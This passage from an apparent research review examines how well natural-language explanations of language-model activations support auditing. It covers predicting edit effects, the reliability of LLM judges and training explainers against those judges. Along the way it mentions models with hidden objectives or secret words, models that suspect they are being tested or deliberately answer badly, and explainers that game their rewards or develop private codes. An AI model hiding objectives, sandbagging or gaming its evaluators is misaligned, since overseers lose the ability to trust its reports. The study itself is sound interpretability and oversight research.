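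Each experiment provides a claim, for instance that renaming the inputs would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points, and somebody can try to predict whether it is true. To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true only if the rate changed by at least 50 points, and as false only if it changed by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because Opus chose them for testing.

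The predictor, another language model, receives the transcript and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can also use one of three tools up to five times. With the NLA, each use returns explanations of up to 32 tokens. The table gives AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
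| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA made Gemini much worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B as the target model either. With Opus as the predictor, Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool uses and tokens. At every setting, the AUC with a tool was between 0.012 below and 0.004 above the AUC from the transcript alone. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

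The predictor did respond to the tools. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. In more than four in five of these changes, it switched to the view that the edit wouldn't matter. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. Among 479 true claims, only three (0.6%) had an NLA explanation that explicitly named the edited factor as a cause of the behaviour. Reading the explanations of every token in the transcript raised this only to 1.2%. Vaguer hints of a connection appeared for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Adding these hints to a prediction from the transcript improved the AUC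 by 0.001.

The explanations could help or mislead Opus in individual cases. In one, a user pasted the code "*&a5" from a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into readable code, and Gemma wrongly described it as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. Opus had to estimate the probability that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding material. The NLA's explanations repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never decompilers, which suggested a memorised association. Opus correctly raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72.

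In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch but didn't name a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The NLA's explanations, which were about listing famous streamers, fit the topic well but pointed to the wrong cause. Opus accepted them because xqc is a famous streamer, and wrongly lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32.

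Karvonen and colleagues argue that the successes on Taboo models and on the model with a hidden objective came on easier tests, because fine-tuning leaves something in the activations that doesn't belong in the conversation. An auditor can look for a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually visible in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", and it is hard to tell which of the many visible features mattered.

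### Training explainers on causal questions

An explainer might do better if its training included questions about causes. Li, Guo and colleagues tried this with activation patching, in which researchers replace a model's activation with one from a different input and see what changes. For example, Qwen3-8B is given "Paris is the capital of", which it would normally complete with "France". The researchers replace its activations at one token, across a quarter of the layers, with an average taken from "Rome is the capital of". The output may change to "Italy" or stay the same.

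The explainer receives the sentence, the location of the change and the replacement vector. It must predict whether the output will change and, if so, what the new output will be. Li, Guo and colleagues balanced the data so that the output changed in about half the cases. In a second task, the explainer must predict how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question will affect the answer. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

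| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training clearly helped, but much of the skill doesn't seem to require special information about Qwen. An explainer can use the fact that Rome is in Italy to predict the likely new output, so it only has to learn when a change at a given location takes effect. Llama learned to do this fairly well. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can.

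Karvonen and colleagues looked for the same advantage on the more varied CHIVE claims and didn't find it. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effect of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Each model predicted the effects on the other's behaviour as well as the other model did itself. They are unsure why this differs from the result of Li, Guo and colleagues, who used the same two models. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear on such varied questions.

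### Poor explanations or uninformative activations

NLAs could be failing these tests for one of two main reasons. The explanations may leave out an answer that the activations contain, or the activations may not contain the answer.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest the second reading for their hint test, since nothing they tried raised the scores after early training. There is good reason to expect this, because an activation comes from one run on one prompt, while the model's response to another prompt depends on its weights and on the activations that prompt would produce. When Gemma processes "max" and "min", its activations may well encode the wrong range, but there is no obvious reason for them to encode that different names would have changed the answer.

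The self-prediction experiments also suggest that activations hold little information about the effect of edits beyond what is in the transcript. A model answering questions about its own transcript has access to its activations from every layer and token. Yet after training on more than 36,000 claims, the models that Karvonen and colleagues studied did only about as well as Opus did from the transcript alone. If the activations held much extra information, we might expect this training to have brought some of it out.

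The activations could still contain some counterfactual information. A model misled by a black square may first have favoured the correct option, and a trace of that preference could remain. NLA training does little to reward the verbalizer for mentioning this trace, because quoting the source text may improve the reconstruction more. If so, training on causal questions should help, as it did for Li, Guo and colleagues, although their explainers were also given the text.

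Training classifiers directly on the activations from the hint test could help separate the two readings. If the classifiers distinguished influenced answers from uninfluenced ones much better than a judge using the NLA's explanations, the explanations would be mainly at fault. If they didn't, the result would be less conclusive, because simple classifiers can miss information in the activations.

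It is also unclear how much room the CHIVE claims left for improvement. Opus already reached an AUC of 0.814 from the transcript, and some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The evidence so far seems to favour the view that single activations contain little information about the effect of ordinary edits, but a better explainer might still find more.

Passing this test wouldn't by itself make a tool useful, because anyone who can run the target model can try an edit and see what it does. Karvonen and colleagues see the test as a proxy for questions that no clean experiment can answer, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested changed its behaviour. An explanation that mentions the suspicion may be correct that it was present, but the failure on easier cases is a reason to doubt that the explanation can also establish what the suspicion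 caused.

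## How far can the judges be trusted?

Nearly all of these judges are language models, and they make mistakes. Researchers report few checks of the judges against human judgement, and most of those checks cover how a judge reads an explanation. Fraser-Taliente et al. and Lek et al. both used judges to measure confabulation claim by claim, but neither group gives an error rate for its judges.

### The checks so far

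| Study | What the judge decides | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | whether an explanation shows awareness of a test | two researchers, 186 explanations | 97% agreement |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | whether an audit report found the root cause | two researchers, 22 reports | instructions adjusted until the grades matched |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | whether a claim about the source text is true | no figures | "generally reliable", with some errors |
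| Li, Guo and colleagues | how well a feature description matches a reference | one person, 100 comparisons | 81.25% weighted agreement |
| Lek and colleagues | all their measures of usefulness, source support and writing | none reported | none |

The 97% agreement is the best result, and it comes from a difficult task. The grader had to distinguish explanations that refer to a test of an AI from those that only describe a task's format. A mention of "MMLU-style question conventions" counted as awareness, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. The agreement shows that the grader reads explanations much as the two researchers do, but not that the NLA described the activation correctly or that the target model suspected it was being tested.

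The 97% agreement is also hard to convert into an error rate for whole transcripts, because a single explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If all the disagreements were false alarms, occurring independently in 3% of explanations, the grader would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of transcripts in which no explanation mentioned a test. It flagged only 4% of the coding sessions, which corresponds to less than 0.1% per explanation. The 186 explanations may have included more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does.

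The 22 audit reports don't provide an independent check on the grader, because the researchers tuned it on the same reports. Even if the grader had agreed with the researchers on every one of 22 new reports, its error rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%, which is as large as the 12% to 15% win rate of agents with an NLA. Agents without an NLA win less than 3% of the time, which suggests that the grader rarely counts their failed reports as wins. But reports that quote NLA explanations contain a different kind of evidence, and the grader could wrongly count more of those as wins.

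The 81.25% agreement between the judge and a person includes partial credit. Li, Guo and colleagues showed the person two features at a time, each with its reference and the explainer's description, and asked which description was better or whether they were equally good. The person and the judge gave the same answer for 64 of the 100 pairs, where random answers would match about a third of the time. They preferred opposite descriptions for only three pairs. For the other 33, one called a tie and the other did not, and the researchers gave partial credit when the judge's two grades were close. For example, a difference of a quarter of the scale counted as 0.75 of an agreement.

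The check compared preferences because a person and a judge might use the grading scale differently. It is therefore better evidence for rankings of descriptions than for the explainer's average grade of 76.2, which depends on how leniently the judge grades.

Lek and colleagues list their reliance on automated judgements among the study's limitations. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did all the judging, so any blind spot it has could affect every measure.

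### Sources of error

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists some well-known weaknesses of language-model judges: sensitivity to prompt wording, a preference for answers in certain positions, and bias from the judge's own knowledge. It also notes that most evaluations either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections, such as combining several prompts.

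A source-support judge's hardest decision is often where a reasonable inference ends. Lek and colleagues count "reasonable entailments" as supported. The text about Jonn Hart mentions a stage name, so a judge can reasonably infer that he is a performer. "Jonn Hart is a singer" goes a little further. A strict judge would reject it, a lenient one would accept it, and a judge trained on text about him might accept it from memory. Requiring a quotation doesn't fully solve this, because the judge could quote "stage name" in support of "singer". People disagree about such cases too, and the annotators for *FActScore* didn't always agree. In the Jonn Hart example, the assertion risk also depended on how the judge divided up the three wrong names.

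A preference for one answer position is easier to deal with, because averaging over both orders can remove most of its effect. Suppose a blind reader with no such preference would give the correct answer a probability of 0.73. A reader that favours the first option might give that answer 0.82 when it comes first and 0.62 when it comes second, for an average of 0.72. This is why Lek and colleagues ask each question about their pairs of similar texts in both orders.

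With activation oracles, the wording of the question affects the explainer as well as the judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested oracles on cases where a model had deliberately answered badly for ethical reasons. Their wordings included "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?". Simple changes like this moved scores by about ten points, while reinforcement learning improved their Opus NLA by only three points on classification. Small differences between oracles therefore mean little unless they appear across several wordings.

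A blind reader can also fill gaps in an explanation from its own knowledge. If an explanation mentions Korean court records and the question asks for the dynasty, a reader may answer "Joseon" because it is the most likely guess. One safeguard is to ask the same question without an explanation and count only the improvement. But this baseline doesn't detect guesses based on a vague clue in the explanation.

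Lek and colleagues use mismatched explanations, which are a stricter control because a reader that always made the most likely guess would be right for one text in each pair and wrong for the other. They found that the reader was at chance on every pair without an explanation, so any success must come from differences between the two explanations. The control doesn't show that those differences accurately describe the activations.

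A second judge, preferably from another developer, can show which verdicts depend on the choice of model, and people can then examine those cases. Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence because both can make the same mistake. For example, both are likely to know that Dallas is in Texas, so both might accept "Texas" as supported by a text that mentions only Dallas.

### Correcting a measured share

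If researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its results without correcting each verdict. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For unsupported claims, it needs two error rates:

- the false-positive rate f, the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly flags as unsupported;
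- the false-negative rate g, the share of unsupported claims that the judge misses.

If s is the true share of unsupported claims, then on average

measured share = s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f

and solving for s gives

s = (measured share − f) / (1 − f − g)

Suppose that an NLA makes 1,000 claims, of which 300 are unsupported, and that the judge has f = 20% and g = 10%. It flags 270 of the 300 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 supported ones. The measured share is therefore 41%, when the true share is 30%. The formula recovers the true value: (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.30. The same judge would produce these results for other NLAs:

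| True share of unsupported claims | Measured share |
|---|---|
| 10% | 27% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 90% | 83% |

The judge makes good NLAs look worse than they are and bad ones look better, so a real improvement of 30 points appears as 21.

Researchers have to estimate f and g by labelling some claims by hand. If they labelled 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims in this example, Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula would give a range of roughly 22% to 38% for the true share, however many claims the judge had processed. The labelled sample doesn't need to match the full set's mix of supported and unsupported claims, because the two error rates enter the formula separately. But each error rate must be the same in both sets. The method also treats the human labels as correct, which is doubtful for borderline inferences.

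Nobody can correct the figures from Lek and colleagues exactly, because the judge's error rates are unknown, but the formula still limits how wrong those figures could be. The judge flagged 92.6% of the assessed claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Unless it flags supported claims more often than unsupported ones, it missed at most 7.4% of the unsupported ones.

The larger worry is that the judge is too strict, because it doesn't have to quote evidence for an "unsupported" verdict. Suppose it wrongly rejected half of all supported claims and missed no unsupported ones. The true share of unsupported claims for the Qwen NLA would then be (0.926 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 85%. For the released Gemma-3-27B NLA, whose measured share of 76.3% was the lowest of the four released NLAs, it would be 53%. Even with a judge this strict, most of the assessed claims would still lack support.

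### Comparing two explainers

Comparisons are more fragile, because the judge may make different errors on the two things being compared. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a new version of a system produces good outputs 65% of the time, up from 63% for the old version. The judge recognises 95% of bad outputs from both versions, but it recognises only 87% of good outputs from the new version, compared with 90% from the old one. The share of outputs judged good therefore falls by 0.25 percentage points, although the system has improved. Judging more outputs doesn't help, because the error is systematic.

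Something similar could happen during NLA training, because writing quality declines and a judge may find it harder to recognise a supported claim in a garbled sentence. Assertion risk would then rise even if the explanations were no less accurate.

Lek and colleagues found rises of up to 11 points. If three quarters of the claims were unsupported throughout, only the remaining quarter could be false positives, so the false-positive rate would have to rise by 44 points to account for the largest increase. That seems unlikely, but a rise of two or three points would need a much smaller change in the judge. A fall in the false-negative rate would have a larger effect because it applies to the unsupported three quarters. A fall of about 15 points would account for the largest increase.

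The remedy is to hand-label some claims from each explainer or checkpoint. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends justifying any decision to use the same estimated error rates for several models. It also warns that when two models are nearly equal, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

### Claims that recur

None of this helps with a claim the judge cannot check, such as that the target model suspects it is being tested. The deletion test is only a weak guide to single claims. Recurrence at neighbouring tokens may also be a sign that a claim is true, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the source text were more often true if they recurred in this way.

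An invented example shows how much checking for recurrence might help. Suppose an NLA makes 400 claims, of which 100 are true, and that 60% of the true claims recur but only 20% of the false ones do. Then 60 true claims and 60 false ones would recur. Half of the recurring claims would be true, compared with a quarter of all claims, but an auditor who trusted every recurring claim would still be wrong half the time.

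Explanations of neighbouring activations also aren't independent evidence, since the activations come from nearly the same text and the same verbalizer describes them. A true claim may appear only once if it concerns something brief. In the case of the rigged code tool, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the references to deception as a sign that Opus had registered the wrong result. A rule that discarded isolated claims would have removed those references.

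Using recurrence to judge claims about the model's reasoning assumes that true claims about reasoning recur in the same way as true claims about the source text.

### Confidence estimates

Another option is to estimate how likely an explainer's answer is to be correct. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of doing this for four oracles, using 20 Taboo models with known secret words. They combined each model with 100 prompts and three questions to the oracle, which gave 6,000 cases per oracle and method. The methods were:

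- written number: the oracle answers, then writes its confidence from 0 to 100;
- fixed labels: the software reads the probability that the oracle assigns to the label "very high" when asked for its confidence;
- answer probability: the software reads the probability that the oracle gave to the word it wrote;
- agreement: the oracle answers twenty times, and the share of the most common answer is the confidence;
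- forced choice: the software scores all 20 possible secret words and picks the likeliest.

A confidence estimate is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, Torrielli and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share that was correct. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band. They also calculated the AUC, which here measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

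The table gives the range across the four oracles. The agreement figures are for answers sampled at a temperature of 1, the standard setting. Temperature controls how much the answers vary.

| Method | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |
| Fixed labels | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
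| Agreement over twenty answers | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |

An oracle's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. For a model hiding the word "blue", the second oracle gave one right answer and one wrong answer, both with 100% confidence. Measuring confidence by agreement over twenty answers instead gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

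Forced choice worked best, and the most confident half of its answers were right at least 90% of the time on every oracle. Almost all the wrong free-text answers were words outside the list of 20, such as "secret" or "password". In 32% to 48% of these cases, forced choice found the right word. The oracle had therefore extracted more from the activations than its written answer showed, so a low free-text score can underestimate what an explainer has recovered.

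An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list of candidates. Agreement and answer probability still help the auditor decide which answers to examine first. Treating agreement as the probability that an answer is correct is riskier, because the best sampling temperature ranged from 1 to 2 depending on the oracle. Torrielli and colleagues could choose a suitable temperature using only five known secret words, by matching the average agreement to the share of correct answers.

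Calibration with known answers doesn't transfer perfectly to new secrets. Adjusting the Qwen3-8B oracle's answer probabilities on a random half of the cases reduced the calibration error on the other half from 0.258 to 0.018. Adjusting them on ten of the secret words reduced the error on the other ten only from 0.172 to 0.128. Some words are much easier to recover than others, so confidence calibrated on one set of words can be wrong for another.

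The study covers only single-word answers from oracles with similar training. An NLA's explanation contains many claims whose wording varies, so measuring agreement would require another judge to decide which claims match. Claims about a model's reasoning also usually have no known answers to calibrate the result against.

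## What happens when a judge's verdicts are used to train the explainer?

A judge that reads the source text can detect a false name that reconstruction misses. Adding the judge's verdicts to the reward could therefore make true explanations more probable. Reconstruction alone seems unlikely to do this, since the NLA that Zhang and Turner started on implausible statements still wrote almost nothing plausible after training. But training may also reward false claims that the judge mistakenly accepts, and an explainer may get better grades by changing how it writes without becoming more accurate.

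### Rewarding accurate claims

Bazzani and Mossing took three NLAs that had finished their 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and trained them for another 50 with a second reward. Claude Opus 4.8 receives the eight explanations of each activation in random order, together with the text up to that point and four sampled continuations, and grades each from 1 to 9 for accuracy. If s is the grade, the new reward is

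reward = −(reconstruction error) + β(s − 5)/4

where β is 0.0213. A grade of 5 changes nothing, while a 9 adds 0.0213 and a 1 subtracts it. These amounts look tiny, but reconstruction errors for the same activation also differ by little, and Bazzani and Mossing chose β so that the judge would account for about half of the variation in reward.

The share of correct claims rose substantially. Opus 4.8 also measured that share, though with different instructions, so some of the gain may come from closer agreement with Opus rather than greater accuracy. Scores on most of the other tests held up. Several of those tests have known answers, such as the author's native language or a Taboo model's secret word, so the NLAs can't have become more accurate simply by leaving everything out.

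The exception was a test of steering. Bazzani and Mossing add a vector for some concept to Qwen3-8B's activations while it reads an unrelated document, and Claude Sonnet checks whether the NLA's explanation mentions the concept. After the 50 extra rounds, the explanations mentioned it less often. This is probably because the judge used in training compares explanations with the text, so an NLA scores lower for reporting something the text doesn't support, even if the activation encodes it.

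This matters for auditing, because auditors use NLAs largely to find what the transcript doesn't show. The judge's instructions are meant to protect such findings by having Opus neither reward nor penalize claims it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state. But the same instructions give the lowest grade to explanations that are "mostly invented, wrong, or uncheckable", so an explanation mainly about the model's suspicions could still score badly. Even if uncheckable claims never affected the grade, training would discourage them indirectly, because an explanation has only 150 tokens and using them on checkable claims can raise the grade.

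Lek and colleagues decided against source-text supervision for a similar reason. They expected it to bias explanations away from information that can be extracted from the activations alone.

### Vague explanations as a safe choice

Bazzani and Mossing limited the supervision to 50 rounds because penalties throughout training had made the explanations vague and full of hedges. For the text with the tags "indie, folk, psychedelic", the ordinary NLA had invented a blog in Washington DC. The NLA penalised throughout training instead described a "Music listing involving release or artist context with informal update elements". This description avoids the false city but is less informative than the tags.

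Simple arithmetic shows why a penalty can have this effect. Suppose that a judge gives 1 point for a correct name, takes away c points for a wrong one, and gives nothing if the explanation contains no name. If the verbalizer would be right with probability p, naming somebody is worthwhile on average only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

The name must be right at least half the time to be worth including when the penalty c is 1, and at least three quarters of the time when c is 3. Dingeto's probes suggest that a single activation often doesn't contain the name, in which case the NLA should leave it out. But a name that is right 60% of the time could be a useful lead for an auditor who can check it, and a penalty of 3 would train the NLA to omit it.

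For the final 50 rounds, the judge's instructions were to give almost no credit for statements that are true but empty. Vagueness still rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on a score assigned by Opus. So telling the judge to value specific claims doesn't fully remove the incentive to be vague, at least when errors are penalized heavily.

Training chatbots to be factual can lead them to add filler, meaning true claims that don't address the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward based on how many of an answer's claims have support. It finds that about two fifths of the long answers contain filler, and that the reward rises with the amount of filler. The reward includes a term for relevance, but the factuality term outweighs it.

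*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that when the reward had no relevance term, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding relevance to the factuality reward raised this to 54.4%, and the share of correct claims was 23.1 points higher than in the original model. With more weight on detail, the model wrote 88% more factual claims than before training and was still much more precise, but the judge preferred its answers only 45.7% of the time. A chatbot without a tight length limit can raise its score by adding safe claims, while an NLA limited to 150 tokens can raise its score by making each claim safer.

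### A better grade with the same claims

Rewards can also fail without making explanations visibly vaguer. Dingeto tried to train the released Qwen NLA to make claims that its reconstructor depends on. The reward measured that dependence clause by clause, and it rose under both training methods. His claim-flip audit, which was separate from the reward, found no improvement. At the 0.05 threshold, 2.1% of specific claims were grounded before training, compared with 2.5% and 2.0% after the two methods. These differences are within the margin of error.

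The NLA had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units the reward scored. Judged by the reward alone, the training would have looked successful.

Dingeto also tested whether a truth judge could help without further training. An NLA wrote five explanations of each activation, and the judge chose the best. A different judge found that 68.8% of the claims in the chosen explanations were false, compared with 74.7% in explanations picked at random. This small gain suggests a difficulty for reinforcement learning too. Reinforcement learning can only raise the probability of explanations the verbalizer already sometimes writes, so a judge's rewards will help little if hardly any of those are accurate.

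### Recovering text and answering questions from it

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) relies much more heavily on judge models. Its method, AVPO, splits the work of an activation oracle between two models. The first, called the inverter, tries to write out the source text from an activation, without being given the questions that will be asked about it. A separate frozen model then answers those questions from the recovered text alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the information was already missing from the recovered text.

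The inverter first learns by ordinary supervised training on short texts of up to 64 tokens. Preference training follows:

1. The inverter writes eight candidate texts for an activation.
2. Qwen3-32B reads each candidate and answers one question about the gist of the source text and one about a detail.
3. Qwen3-32B then acts as the judge, grading each answer from 0 to 4 against the source text.
4. A simple rule compares the proper nouns and numbers in the candidate with those in the source.
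5. The candidate with the best combined score becomes the preferred text and the worst becomes the rejected one. Training makes the first more probable relative to the second.

The combined score weights gist at 35%, detail at 35% and wording at 30%. The wording score is an F1, which combines the share of the source's names and numbers that the candidate recovers with the share of the candidate's names and numbers that appear in the source. Zhao and colleagues give an example where the source contains Alice, Paris and 2024, and the candidate contains Alice and London. Only Alice matches, out of three items in the source and two in the candidate, so the score is 2 × 1/(3 + 2) = 0.4.

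On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, AVPO's best gist score was 0.625, compared with 0.454 for the best earlier explainer. Its best detail score was 0.624, compared with 0.531. The contrast between good and bad candidates was important. In a test on a smaller model, fine-tuning on the preferred texts alone raised the gist score only from 0.254 to 0.257, while preference training on the same data raised it to 0.334.

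However, the same Qwen3-32B pipeline provided both the training rewards and the test scores, and the competing explainers had not been trained against it. Zhao and colleagues had checked the judge beforehand by comparing its grades for 2,000 answers with those of GPT-4.1-mini, a model from another developer, and found a rank correlation of 0.88. This supports the choice of judge, but the two models' grades may still diverge on texts from an explainer trained to score well with one of them.

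Zhao and colleagues also report measures that were not part of the reward, which show what else changed. The table compares the Llama inverter before and after four rounds of preference training. The harmful requests and patient summaries were new kinds of text for the inverter.

| Measure | Graded by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist | reward judge | 0.415 | 0.593 |
| Detail | reward judge | 0.500 | 0.624 |
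| Aim of a harmful request | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Patient's main complaint | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Patient's age, within two years | fixed rule | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Patient's sex | fixed rule | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Share of answers with an invented patient name | fixed rule | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Share of texts that are highly repetitive | fixed rule | 0.006 | 0.284 |

The third and fourth rows are good evidence that part of the improvement is real, since a different model graded them and the tasks were new. But Qwen3-32B still read the recovered texts and answered the questions, so a text that suits Qwen in particular would have kept its advantage.

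The patient's age and sex became much harder to recover. Qwen also scores 0.70 on sex when it receives no text, so the recovered texts no longer helped with this question. Zhao and colleagues think this information was lost because the questions used in the reward rarely concerned such attributes. The explainer seems to have learned to leave them out to convey more of what the judge was grading.

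AVPO invented a patient name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for the other explainers. This improvement probably comes from the two-step design, which lets the inverter leave a name out, rather than from the judge, because the inverter's rate was already 6% before preference training.

AVPO is also limited by its goal, which is text inversion. Even if better grades made its results accurate, an auditor would learn little about what the model had concluded from the text.

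### Independent evidence after training

A judge's mistakes depend only on how the explainer happens to write, until the explainer is trained on the judge's verdicts. An explanation with a high grade then gets the same reward whether it is true or the judge made a mistake, so training makes both kinds more probable.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose the source text supports 30% of an NLA's claims, and the judge accepts 90% of supported claims and 10% of unsupported ones. The judge then accepts 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of all claims. Now suppose training leaves the share of supported claims at 30% but teaches the NLA to phrase unsupported claims as plausible inferences, and the judge accepts half of these. The judge's acceptance rate rises to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 62%, although the source text supports no more of the claims than before.

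| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the text supports | 30% | 30% |
| Unsupported claims that the judge accepts | 10% | 50% |
| Claims that the judge accepts overall | 34% | 62% |
| Estimate corrected with the original error rates | 30% | 65% |

The last row uses the kind of correction Lee and colleagues recommend for an imperfect judge. The correction works before training but makes the error slightly worse afterwards, because training has changed the judge's error rate. To fix this, researchers would have to hand-label a new sample of claims from the trained NLA.

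Once a judge's verdicts have been used for training, they are useful mainly for checking that training increased the reward. To find out whether explanations became more truthful, researchers need a judge that wasn't used in training. Because two judges can miss the same errors, they also need tasks with known answers that the reward didn't use. Such measures revealed the problems in the studies above: steering for Bazzani and Mossing, the age and sex of patients for AVPO, and the flip audit for Dingeto. The choice of tasks matters because results on a task that resembles the reward too closely are likely to improve along with it.

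The same caution applies when researchers use a judge to choose between finished versions of an explainer. If they try many versions and keep the one with the highest grade, they partly select for the judge's mistakes. The effect should be smaller than when the judge's grades are used as a reward, because a reward shapes every round of training.

### A reward for denoising

Lek and colleagues aimed to reduce false claims without training the verbalizer on a judge's verdicts. Ordinary reconstruction training doesn't reward a detail that narrows down the possible activations without moving their average. Their Flow-NLA still uses reconstruction, but it gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to predict the noise. The verbalizer is rewarded if its explanation makes the noise easier to predict.

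The noisy copy is

x_t = a_t x + b_t ε, with a_t² + b_t² = 1

where x is the activation after a fixed rescaling, ε is random noise, and a_t and b_t set how much of each goes into the mixture. If ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, the reward for an explanation z of an activation h is

R(h, z) = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ, from λ = −8 to λ = 8

Here λ = log(a_t²/b_t²), which is low when the copy is mostly noise and high when it is mostly signal.

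Lek and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the earlier example of an activation that can point right, left, up or down with equal probability. The true direction is right, (1, 0). The noise happens to move it to about (0.55, 0.5), which is nearly as close to up as to right. With noise of the size they use in this example, the best possible estimates work out as follows:

| Explanation | Probability of right | Probability of up | Best estimate | Squared error |
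|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 44% | (0.48, 0.41) | 0.44 |
| "Horizontal" | 96% | 0% | (0.91, 0) | 0.01 |
| "Vertical" | 0% | 94% | (0, 0.88) | 1.78 |

The remaining probability is split between left and down. "Horizontal" earns nothing under the ordinary reward, because right and left average to zero. Here it rules out the main alternative and removes nearly all the error. The false explanation "vertical" makes the estimate much worse.

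About 96% of the variation in reward between competing explanations came from the middle half of the noise range, between λ = −4 and λ = 4. With almost no noise, the reconstructor can read the activation directly and doesn't need the explanation. With almost nothing but noise, it can only predict the average, as in ordinary NLA training.

Lek and colleagues trained ordinary and Flow-NLAs for the same three target models. The figures compare the final versions from separate training runs.

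| Target model | Assertion risk, ordinary | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | Classification, ordinary | Classification, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Assertion risk fell by 8.5 to 17 points, while a blind reader could classify the texts about as well as before. Writing defects fell by a third to a half. Predictions of the target model's behaviour got slightly worse for two of the three models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did all the grading, but its verdicts were not used in the reward, so the drop in assertion risk can't come from training against that grader.

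Flow-NLA improves on ordinary NLAs mostly by avoiding an increase in assertion risk. Late in training, its risk was close to or below its level after the supervised phase, while the ordinary NLAs' risk had risen by up to 11 points. Most of the checkable claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues also caution that the runs differed in other ways, which makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to the new reward.

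The reward also isn't guaranteed to favour true English statements. In the table, "vertical" does badly because the reconstructor decodes the word by its ordinary meaning. But the explainer and reconstructor train together, so "vertical" could become a private code for activations that point right or left and get the same reward as the true word.

### Training the target model

Dingeto's method, RECAP, makes a larger change. It leaves the verbalizer's reward alone and trains the target model to store certain facts in a form that is easy to read. During training, small linear classifiers, called heads, read the model's activations and try to predict facts about the text. The total loss is

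loss = (error in predicting the next word) + w × (error of the heads)

where w sets how much the heads matter. The model can reduce the second term by keeping the chosen facts easy to find. A record of the text supplies the correct answers, so no language model has to judge anything.

In the artificial stories, verbalizers trained afterwards on the altered models' activations stated the chosen content correctly nearly 100% of the time, and the private codes disappeared. For the story about Mia, the new explanation correctly put her in a forest with a compass instead of at a market with a mirror.

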